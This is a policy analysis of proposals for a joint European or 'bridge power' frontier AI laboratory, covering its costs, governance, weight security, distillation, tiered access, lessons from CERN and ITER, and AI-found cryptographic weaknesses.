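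The founders could also reduce the temptation by agreeing on military use in advance. Brundage has not settled this question but considers allowing defensive work. For example, the model might help every member's armed forces find weaknesses in their own computers. A president who then demanded the weights would find it harder to call the order defensive, and staff would have firmer grounds for refusing. None of this would stop a determined government that controlled the buildings. Allies who could not accept that risk would have to insist on training and keeping the newest models outside the United States, and no American government is likely to sign a treaty requiring that.

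## The joint developer, second form: a coalition that competes with the leading companies

Countries that cannot persuade the United States to share its most advanced AI could try to build their own. A joint laboratory would not need a worldwide treaty, because it would not try to stop American or Chinese companies from training models. It would only have to keep up with them, though that would be hard. Its members would be rich, mid-sized countries that want frontier models nobody abroad can switch off.

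### A European laboratory for trustworthy AI

The Centre for Future Generations has published the most detailed plan, in two reports. *CERN for AI* (2024) works out how big the laboratory should be, and *Building CERN for AI* (2025) designs the institution.

The laboratory would aim to build trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task and whose behaviour people can predict and check. Nobody yet knows how to build them. The Centre doubts that companies will find out, because they mostly copy one another's methods. The laboratory would instead back between three and ten neglected lines of research at once, such as interpretability, or systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do.

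The Centre advises Europe not to try to beat American companies at their own method, but its shopping list would suit any of them. It wants 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two AI processors. It argues that any promising idea will need a great deal of computing before it becomes a competitive model, and that good researchers go where the machines are. These are its estimates for the first three years:

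| Item | Cost (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| Superchips, at about €65,000 each | 13 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.5 |
| Connections between the chips | 5 |
| 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 1.5 |
| Maintenance and other running costs | 1 |
| Total | 31.5 |

The researchers would work together in one well-connected city, and the machines would be housed at one to five other sites with space and clean power. Giving every member country a share of the machines would be easier politically but would slow large training runs.

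The Centre chose 200,000 superchips because it thought that number would match the leading companies in 2026. As of late 2026, no government has ordered them.

### Programme directors and politicians

The laboratory would borrow its research model from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now called DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA finds unusual people, gives each of them a budget and a difficult goal, and mostly leaves them alone. In the Centre's version, a programme director would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts. Directors who succeeded could then hire people and award grants with little paperwork for five to seven years. The Centre would accept the failure of nine out of ten programmes if the tenth were important enough.

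ARPA pays outside universities and companies to do most of its work, which would not suit a project that has to protect model weights. The Centre therefore adds permanent in-house teams for sensitive research and large training runs. This also helps politically, since outside programmes could bring money to many member countries while the secret work stayed at one site. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to fundamental research, so that work on quick products could not displace it.

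A board with one political representative from each member country would appoint the director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models. Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and companies could advise but not vote. Two panels of independent experts would report to the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on whether its models were safe to scale up or release. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once that became too risky, it would license weights to vetted companies. It would keep the weights of its most dangerous models private and sell access to those models.

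Full members would be EU countries and their close partners, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would pay less, have no vote, and see only the less sensitive work. Defences for that work would stop opportunistic thieves. Defences for the more sensitive work should stop organised criminals and most operations by capable intelligence agencies.

The Centre's preferred legal basis is Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to set up joint undertakings for research. A joint undertaking can take public and private money, set its own pay and distribute profits. The Centre notes that one joint undertaking, EuroHPC, opened ten months after the Commission proposed it. EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules that the law did not require and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

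The laboratory's programmes would run for at least five years, but its chips would last about four years and its first €35 billion would last three. The Centre acknowledges that the laboratory would need long-term commitments beyond that sum. In practice, it would have to ask for them before any of its programmes had finished.

### Bridge powers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint*, published in November 2025, extends the idea beyond Europe. Its 29 authors include Bengio and CAIRNE's chair, Hoos. It defines "bridge powers" as countries with good researchers, useful data and some computing, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone.

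According to the blueprint, if these countries rely on American or Chinese models, the suppliers can raise prices, copy their data or cut them off. If they use less AI to avoid this, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The Oxford group compares four ways out: importing closed models, adopting open ones, supporting national companies, and forming a partnership. Only the partnership scores well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. But it is the only one of the four that doesn't exist yet, and its competitiveness is the main point in dispute.

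The economic argument for sharing is better. Training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost. The cost of running the model depends on the number of users, and each country can pay for its own users.

The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A leading company may pay for several such runs and clusters in a year. The training figures leave out salaries and are based on costs growing 2.4-fold a year. With the 3.5-fold growth that the Centre for Future Generations cites elsewhere, the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion.

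The blueprint covers governance in less detail than the Centre does. It would put the work at a few core sites. Members could contribute money, machines, data or people, and might receive licences in proportion. Appointed managers would make most decisions, to avoid the slow consensus-building that has held back other international projects. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, publish them or run them centrally.

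Airbus is the encouraging precedent, because several European countries together broke into a market that American companies dominated. But Airbus, which France and West Germany founded in 1970, did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. It could bring out a design some years after Boeing's and still sell it because airlines keep aeroplanes for decades, whereas an AI model can be outdated within a year.

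### The danger of dependence

When the Oxford group wrote about a foreign government cutting off access to AI, the danger was mostly hypothetical. Then, on 12 June 2026, an American order barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

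The government was apparently worried about a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that American allies should worry because they lost access as a side effect of a domestic decision, which left them nothing to negotiate about.

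This is good evidence that the risk is real, but weaker evidence that it is large. Access returned within weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company that used Fable 5 to draft letters could switch to another model the same day. Switching was harder for a company that had built it into its customer service or software. As more businesses do this, the next interruption will do more harm. A later order might also cover every American developer.

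Even with their own laboratory, the members would depend on American chips, as the Oxford group accepts. But chips that have already arrived keep working, whereas a supplier can switch off a hosted model in minutes. The members would therefore risk a slow decline rather than a sudden loss, which would give them time to respond.

Europe could instead bargain for access to other people's models. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) considers both approaches and concentrates on bargaining because building would be so expensive. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports that the strategy's main request is for €100 billion to help raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030. That capacity would give Europe bargaining power if American companies needed European data centres. Bengio sat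 on the council of experts behind the strategy less than a year after signing the Oxford blueprint, although contributors did not have to endorse everything in the strategy.

Leicht also thinks bargaining is the best option, but it works only if the other government weighs the cost of upsetting its allies. Leicht says nobody in Washington seriously considered that cost in June. Leicht sees no real substitute for a frontier laboratory if the American government keeps behaving this way and the best models matter as much as their makers believe. The argument depends on two predictions, one about American politics and one about how much better the best model will be than the next best. On the second, the European Commission says the experts consulted by the EU's AI Office consider models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute".

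### What Europe has and what the leaders spend

The sums under discussion differ enormously:

| Project or spender | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| European Future AI Initiative | Over €1 billion | First phase, mostly private pledges |
| AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money | Up to seven sites, most of it not yet committed |
| The Centre's laboratory | €31.5 billion | Three years, without any funding so far |
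| A serious European attempt to catch up | About €800 billion | Three years, by a 2026 estimate |
| American technology companies | Over $400 billion | Spending in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure |
| Anthropic | About $895 billion | Future commitments, mostly for computing |

The figure for American companies comes from Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*. Fortune reported Anthropic's spending commitments from the company's securities filing of November 2026. The Centre's €31.5 billion is about 4% of those commitments.

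That comparison is somewhat unfair to the laboratory, because Anthropic's commitments presumably run for many years and much of the computing will serve paying customers rather than train models. The Centre's budget would cover the leading cluster and training run that the Oxford group projects for 2028, with roughly $9 billion left over, so on those projections a coalition could afford to reach the frontier once.

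The €800 billion estimate is much more discouraging, at 25 times the Centre's figure from two years earlier. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) attributes it to the *Transformative AI Strategy*. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of catching up, and costs have risen since 2024. But even if the newer estimate is four times too high, the project would cost €200 billion. The EU has borrowed close to €800 billion only once, when its leaders agreed to raise more than €700 billion during the pandemic.

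The EU has a €200 billion plan for AI, which von der Leyen announced in Paris in 2025. Warso (2026) explains in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* that €50 billion came from existing programmes, probably with some national money. Private investors pledged the other €150 billion on conditions, and might have invested much of it in European AI anyway. None of this is a budget for one laboratory. The grants aimed at the frontier are small. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers a fortieth of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* promises teams up to €25 million each, then help for up to three finalists to raise up to €1 billion.

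The next opportunity is the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are now negotiating. In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists asked for a large, dedicated AI budget in it, warning that anything left out would have to wait until 2035. IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026) notes that they named no figure. The same month, an EU envoy gave Europe a year to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Even at EuroHPC's speed, founding the laboratory would take most of that time. (The Centre was already warning in 2024 that this might be Europe's last chance, so these deadlines are perhaps best read as expressions of urgency.)

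### Machines, people and allies

To build a frontier model, the coalition would need computers and staff as well as money. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The Oxford group expected five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. But the EU's tender is so delayed that even the first, smaller machines are unlikely before the end of 2028.

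The blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This counts a French researcher who has spent fifteen years at a Californian company as someone France might persuade to return. Some such researchers would come for a good salary and a worthwhile mission, but the figure shows where researchers were born more than where they want to live.

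Two American companies also show that money doesn't guarantee success. The Oxford group thinks Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite its huge computing resources, partly because it had too few leading researchers. Leicht notes that xAI has been renting its computers to Anthropic. A public laboratory would have less money than either company and would have to satisfy more governments.

The coalition might also lose members. The Centre wants Britain among the founders, but Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees. The United States could offer any member new data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht expects a core of the EU, Canada and Australia, and suggests that they irrevocably hand over most of the money and machines in advance. That would make leaving expensive, but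 parliaments would be much more reluctant to approve membership.

### Following the leaders at a distance

Supporters reply that the coalition does not need to match American spending. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral spent much less to build models somewhat behind the best ones. A follower knows which methods work and can skip the leader's failed experiments.

Waiting a year could save a lot of money. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in computing needs every two years, which implies a fall of about 3.2-fold in one year. The Oxford projection puts the leading training run at $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. If cost falls in proportion to computing needs, a follower could match the 2027 model in 2028 for about $0.9 billion. Its final training run would cost nearly seven eighths less than the leaders' run that year, though it would still have to pay for researchers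 and its own experiments.

Followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders so far. The Oxford blueprint puts the best open models three months behind the closed ones in some abilities, but elsewhere gives the lag as more than six months. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies six to 12 months behind. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still only some months behind the leading American ones.

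This makes a cheap laboratory look feasible but less necessary. If the laboratory's model is a year behind and a Chinese model that anyone can download is six months behind, most businesses will use the Chinese one. In 2024, the Centre concluded that if open models could compete at the frontier, it would make less sense for the laboratory to build everything from scratch and more sense to improve the safety and usefulness of the open models.

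The Oxford group warns against relying on open models for long. Some licences exclude military use. Governments may stop developers from publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough, and leading companies may use their own AI to speed up research and widen their lead. These worries are reasonable, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the coalition would start from the last good open model rather than from nothing. A team of a few hundred people who knew how to retrain such models would be a much cheaper precaution than a frontier laboratory, if it also had access to a large cluster in an emergency.

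### Who would pay for reliability?

A slightly less capable model might still sell if customers could trust it more. The Oxford group regards reliable AI as an unmet need, especially in industries that must control their tools, and thinks countries with strong courts and data protection are well placed to supply it. The Centre cites a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26% more likely to adopt it. But organisations may come to trust AI because they have used it, so the finding does not show that trust leads to adoption.

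The leading companies also have strong reasons to sell reliable products, since a bank will not keep paying for a model that invents account balances. More capable models tend to make fewer mistakes on ordinary work. If an American model misreads one invoice in a thousand and a European model misreads five, the bank will probably choose the American one, even if European engineers can explain their model's mistakes.

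The laboratory has a better case where customers cannot check the product themselves. A defence ministry that wants to know whether a model contains a hidden back door would need access to its training data, its intermediate versions and the people who made it, which no foreign company is likely to give. An electricity grid operator might accept a slower model if it came with a proof that it could never issue certain commands. This market probably exists, but it consists largely of governments and regulated industries, and the members would have to promise to buy. These customers may also want specialised models more often than one very large general one.

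### Another competitor in the race

Advocates of a single worldwide project argue that the race already makes developers careless, and the coalition would add another competitor. The coalition's supporters expect it to do more good than harm. The Oxford group hopes that a responsible laboratory would attract researchers who dislike how the companies behave, and so force the companies to improve. The laboratory would also give the coalition's members a stronger voice in negotiations about international rules.

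Getting closer to the leading companies would give the laboratory more influence over them, but it would also add to the competitive pressure. A laboratory two years behind would put little pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but they would also have little reason to copy its safety rules. If it were only two months behind, they would notice the rules, but they would have less time to test their own models before it overtook them. Publishing the weights of its early models would also help other developers trying to catch up.

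Competition might also push the laboratory to abandon its good intentions. The Centre criticises OpenAI for publicly promising computing power to its safety team and then denying it because other work seemed more urgent. A director whose model was falling behind, and whose board wanted something to show taxpayers, would face a similar temptation. Reserving a quarter of spending for fundamental research offers some protection, as long as the board cannot vote to suspend the rule.

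The laboratory seems most likely to improve safety if it finds methods that the leading companies can use in their own models. It could then help without overtaking them. But these methods would come mainly from its fundamental research, and a research hub or safety body could do much of the same work. A quarter of the budget is reserved for that research, about €8 billion over three years at the Centre's prices.

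### Three years in and a generation behind

Suppose the coalition opens its laboratory in 2027 with the Centre's budget. By 2030 it has spent the money, and its best model can do what the leading American companies' models could do a year earlier. A free Chinese model is about as good. The members have to decide whether to pay for another three years.

Selling the laboratory's assets would recover only part of the cost. The Centre suggested in 2024 that an unsuccessful laboratory could rent out its machines. But if chips and their connections lose value evenly over four years, those bought for €18 billion would have fallen in value to €4.5 billion. Including the buildings, the members' assets would be worth about €11 billion, roughly a third of what they had paid.

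The strongest reason to continue would be insurance against losing access to American models. The laboratory costs about €10.5 billion a year. If the members put the chance of losing access at one in ten each year, the laboratory would break even by saving them €105 billion each time it happened. That is about 0.6% of the EU's annual output, so a saving of this size is conceivable. But the saving has to be measured against the next best model they could use. As long as the free Chinese model is equally good, the laboratory saves them money only in work for which they would not trust a Chinese model, such as defence or running the power grid.

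The laboratory would also have trained several thousand people. Some could advise their governments in negotiations or test foreign models for them, and others would start companies. The Oxford group lists such benefits and argues that the investment would bring some return even if the laboratory fell short of the frontier. But it also says that only frontier-competitive models would make the members less vulnerable to dependency and weakness, and by that standard the laboratory would have missed its main goal. Members that mostly wanted trained people could have got them more cheaply from a research hub.

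The members could reasonably continue if ministries and grid operators were already using the laboratory's model for work they would not give to a foreign one. If not, the members should keep the best of the fundamental research and a small team that can retrain open models, and rent out the rest of the machines while they are still worth something. The countries that host the machines would probably vote against this, and because votes depend partly on investment, they might be able to block it. The founders should therefore write this test into the founding regulation, name an outside body to run it, and require a new vote to continue rather than a vote to stop.

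## How the models trade off openness, security and national interests

The members of a competing coalition would pay a great deal for an AI model that nobody abroad could switch off, and would eventually stop publishing its weights. Under the other laboratory models, members would balance openness, security and national interests differently. Dividing each aim into parts makes comparison easier, because a laboratory can be open in one way and closed in another. For example, CERN publishes its findings for everyone, but any member state can veto a new member.

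### Comparing the models

Openness can mean that outsiders can read the laboratory's findings, that they can use or study its AI models, or that their countries can join. Security can mean protection against theft of weights, methods or test questions, or against misuse, in which somebody does harm with something the laboratory willingly provided. A government's national interests may include getting its money back as contracts and jobs, gaining know-how, or having control, which covers both a say in the institution and independence from foreign suppliers.

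The ratings in the table are judgements. "High" means the institution would do well on that point if it worked roughly as its supporters intend.

| | Research hub | Safety body | Compute pool | Standards setter | Joint developer: worldwide | Joint developer: coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open results | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Open models | High | Low | Medium | Has no models | Low | Medium, later low |
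| Open membership | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Security against theft | High (little to steal) | Medium | Medium | High (little to steal) | High | Medium |
| Security against misuse | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Money returned | Low | Low | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Know-how | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Control | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low, except for the host | High |

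Some of these ratings are open to argument. The research hub rates high on membership even though EFAI has only seven member states, because a laboratory that publishes everything has no technical reason to exclude anyone. The compute pool rates well on money because members get computing hours they can count, and often a site, although most of the money for chips goes abroad. It rates badly on misuse because it promises not to look at its users' work. The safety body may find a danger early, but only others can act on the warning. A standards setter's limits work only where governments enforce them.

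The worldwide project is the hardest to rate. Its "medium" for membership averages two very different designs, since MAGIC would be open to any state that accepted its ban, whereas the American-led plans start with a few allies. The high ratings for security assume that the ban on outside training works. If it doesn't, someone outside the project may have the most dangerous model. The coalition rates high on control even though it uses American chips, because the chips it has already installed would keep working after a dispute with the US government.

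No institution in the table combines open models with good protection against misuse, and none is likely to, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Open membership is easier to combine with security. The number of countries an institution can safely admit seems to depend mostly on what sensitive material it holds. A standards setter could admit almost every country, because it would hold little worth stealing apart from its test questions and whatever its inspectors learned.

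### What it takes to guard a model

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | What they might put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest employees | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
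| 4 | Leading intelligence agencies, in routine operations | 100 experts, a year and $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their most important operations | 1,000 experts, several years and $1 billion |

A hub that publishes its models could manage with the first or second security level. A compute pool needs about the third, because its users store valuable models on its machines. The Centre for Future Generations plans roughly the second level for its laboratory's less sensitive work and a level between the third and fourth for the rest. A single worldwide project would need the fifth, as Brundage recommends.

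RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, reducing the number of people who can read them, watching for disloyal staff and hiring experts to attack the defences. At the highest security level, the machines holding the weights would be almost completely cut off from other networks. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

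An international laboratory would have to decide which countries' agencies should help protect its model weights. The agencies best able to defend the weights are also among those best able to steal them. If American experts designed the defences, the other members would have to trust them not to leave themselves a way in, and the Americans would have to trust the other members' vetting of staff.

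Strong protection also slows research. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but a foreign agency could bribe or threaten anyone who can read them. A laboratory could let its researchers run approved experiments without being able to copy anything out. This would work well enough for planned measurements, but less well when a researcher wants to follow up an unexpected result right away.

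### Why secrecy costs members

A government deciding whether to join will compare the fee with what it will be able to see and use. Secrecy makes membership less valuable to governments without full access, but those with full access have good reason to keep others out, because each additional member could leak. If each member independently had a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 13% with EFAI's seven members (1 − 0.98⁷) and 55% with 39 members, the number in EuroHPC. Real leaks are not independent, and one careless ministry may be a bigger risk than twenty careful ones, but members still have a reason to keep the group small.

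Companies face the same pressure, since one reliable government is easier to deal with than several. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models. Sam Altman thought it important that testing happen "at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*.

CERN has mostly avoided this problem. In *New CERNs for a fractured world*, Lynn and Salzman (2024) credit it with keeping national interests out of its decisions by excluding military work, letting scientists make most of the choices about projects, and sharing its intellectual property. They want similar organisations for AI and other problems. They also mention that some people value CERN's cafeterias, where scientists from different countries can talk unofficially. At a laboratory operating at RAND's fifth level, those conversations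 would be a security risk, so CERN's approach suits AI research with few secrets much better than it suits work on frontier models.

Even CERN has restricted whom it works with. Russia was never a member state, but it was an observer, and its institutes helped build the Large Hadron Collider's detectors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's Council suspended the country's observer status and stopped new collaborations, but left existing ones running. The Council later decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse on 30 November 2024, and several hundred researchers at Russian institutes lost their access. Russian physicists who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. Despite Ukrainian objections, CERN also kept working with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which Russia hosts and largely funds.

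The quarrel also led CERN's main experiments to delay the formal publication of finished papers for about a year, because some physicists did not want their names beside those of Russian institutes. The experiments eventually listed the Russian authors without their institutes. Anyone could read the findings online during the delay, so CERN's results stayed open even though it had closed part of its membership.

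CERN could take two years and nine months to end its work with the departing physicists because they knew little that could hurt anyone. An AI laboratory with a frontier model would have to block a hostile member's staff the same day. Those staff would still know its training methods, and might know which defences were weak. A joint developer therefore needs to agree on an expulsion procedure before it admits anyone, even though this is awkward to discuss at a founding conference.

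### Tiers of access

Most proposals try to reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by giving different groups different levels of access. The public might use a model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, vetted testers might use it without the blocks, and only a few staff could read the weights. Companies already do something similar. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity, it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

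Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much a middle tier can achieve. It began in April with partners including Microsoft and Google, which used AI to look for flaws in software. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that it grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. None of these organisations needed a copy of the weights. But Anthropic, a private American company, decided who could take part, and many governments would prefer to make that choice themselves.

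A system of tiers can fail in several ways. A trusted tester may share a password or describe a finding to a friend. Governments excluded from the middle tier will lobby to join it, so it tends to grow. Officials may also put information in a secret tier because it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an American government exercise in 2024 that found 139 new ways to get around AI systems' safeguards. The government never published the report, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. An international laboratory's findings could embarrass more governments, so someone other than its member states should be able to order their release.

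### Copying a model through its answers

Users who follow every security procedure can still copy some of a model's abilities through *distillation*, in which a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The developer never needs to see the strong model's weights. If 1,000 accounts each asked 500 questions a day, they would collect 30 million answers in two months, and no single account would look especially busy.

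On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict people from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July.

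Sources also disagree about how much distillation helps. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one of several factors. Neither account is neutral, since the official had a policy to defend and the other two were close to the accused. But all three agree that distillation helps, and that is enough to weaken the usual argument for structured access, that the owner can share a model without giving it away.

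A laboratory could limit the number of questions, check who is asking and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. These measures also hinder honest users. For example, a safety tester who asks 100,000 slightly different questions to find a gap in the safeguards looks much like a distiller.

In a joint laboratory, a company that distills the laboratory's model, by training its own model on the answers, may come from a paying member country. The Polish government may consider this the know-how it paid for if a Polish company uses the answers to train a small model for Polish hospitals. But if a French company uses the same method to compete with the laboratory, the other members may call it theft. Proposals for structured access should therefore specify who may train on the answers, for what purpose, and whether a member keeps that right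 after leaving.

### Contracts in return, and what they cost ITER

Governments that pay for a laboratory have to justify the expense at home, and they can point to a new factory much more easily than to a share in a discovery. CERN collects money from its members and then checks whether each gets a fair share of the contracts. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, went much further in directing work to its members.

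China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER agreement in 2006. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts instead of money. Every member has access to all the know-how from the project. But each also wanted its own companies to learn by making difficult components, so they divided the work on some of them. South Korea makes four of the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel, and the EU makes the other five. Six members produced superconducting wire for the same set of magnets.

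ITER's founders hoped to start experiments in about 2016 and to build the reactor for around €5 billion. In 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034 and the first runs with full fusion fuel to 2039, and asked for another €5 billion. Estimates of the total cost now start above €20 billion. Nobody can give an exact figure, because each member pays its own suppliers in its own currency.

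Dividing the work was only part of ITER's problem. Nobody had built such a machine before, the pandemic closed factories, and the French nuclear regulator held up the assembly. The detectors at CERN's collider work, even though they also contain parts from institutes in dozens of countries. But when sections of ITER's vessel arrived with edges that did not fit together properly, the central organisation had to negotiate with agencies that had their own budgets and contracts. ITER is stronger evidence that dividing the work delays the correction of mistakes than that it causes them.

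The arrangement also makes it harder to remove a member. Russia remained in ITER after 2022 and delivered one of the reactor's giant ring-shaped magnets the following winter. The other members needed parts that Russian factories were already making. CERN, by contrast, could let its agreement with Russia lapse and replace the people and money it lost.

An AI laboratory would have fewer contracts to share among its members. The Centre for Future Generations' budget for a laboratory is €31.5 billion, of which €18 billion is for chips and the connections between them, and most of that would go to foreign suppliers. Members would compete for the remaining €13.5 billion. Much of this would be spent wherever the machines were, so every government would want to host some of them.

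Dividing the chips between sites slows training. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights together and exchange a correction to every weight after each step, at two bytes per correction. Sending those two terabytes takes 16 seconds even over a link of one terabit a second. If the step takes less time than that, the chips spend most of their time waiting. Researchers have found ways to exchange corrections far less often, so the delay is shrinking, but a laboratory that wants to keep up with the leaders will not want to accept even a small delay to give a member's construction industry work. It would do better to copy CERN by collecting cash, choosing the best site, and compensating the other members with research posts and computing hours.

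### Where Switzerland stands

Switzerland hosts CERN, but in 2025 it seemed likely to be left out of Europe's equivalent for AI. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, told Swissinfo that the worst case would be if the EU excluded Switzerland on strategic grounds, as it already does with outsiders in areas such as cybersecurity.

Switzerland's position has since improved. Euresearch (2026), the Swiss advice service for EU research, confirms that Swiss researchers can again lead Horizon Europe projects and receive EU money for them. E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026) reports that the country also rejoined ITER in January, through the EU's fusion agency. Parliament granted an extra 58.3 million francs for the compulsory contributions in 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects*). Only the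 Swiss People's Party opposed the payment, complaining that the EU was taking advantage of Switzerland by raising the price.

Switzerland is also one of the non-EU countries in EuroHPC, according to UA.News' *Canada to join EU supercomputer network*. Canada joined on 30 October, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). The EU can also let a country pay to join only part of a programme. Japan has joined the part of Horizon Europe that covers subjects such as health, energy and climate, and will pay for its own researchers' participation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s Horizon Europe expands global reach as Japan joins funding programme*.

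The newest AI schemes have a narrower membership. All 18 countries that The Brussels Times lists as joint buyers of gigafactory computing time belong to the EU, and so do EFAI's seven founders. This does not prove that Switzerland was shut out, since nine EU members have not signed the gigafactory agreement either. Swiss companies may still be able to buy computing time, subject to screening, but they would not have the say over the machines that comes with membership. The EU seems more willing to share research with outsiders who pay than to share the computers that are supposed to make it independent.

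### A weakness in widely used encryption

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. For instance, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but very hard to work out the primes from the result. Suppose the laboratory's AI finds a shortcut for one of these problems. Nobody has yet used it to break a real key, but someone with enough computing power probably could. Bank transfers, medical records and diplomatic messages would be at risk.

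In a similar case, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share the weaknesses. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that a senior British cybersecurity official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

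The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

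Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, whereas VandeHei found it unclear whether they all did. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took the joint statement as a sign that testing continues. These accounts may be compatible, since a company can keep measuring its new models' abilities without trying to turn a weakness into an attack.

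The companies had published other discoveries. In July, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Publishing the attack did no harm because no production system was affected. In November, Anthropic published theoretical papers on newer encryption after giving outside cryptographers two weeks to examine them. It withheld only the findings about encryption already in use.

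### Should the research slow down?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies, but does not treat caution about publishing as a reason to slow the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because it has survived many attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it is not obvious which side of the argument this interest favours.

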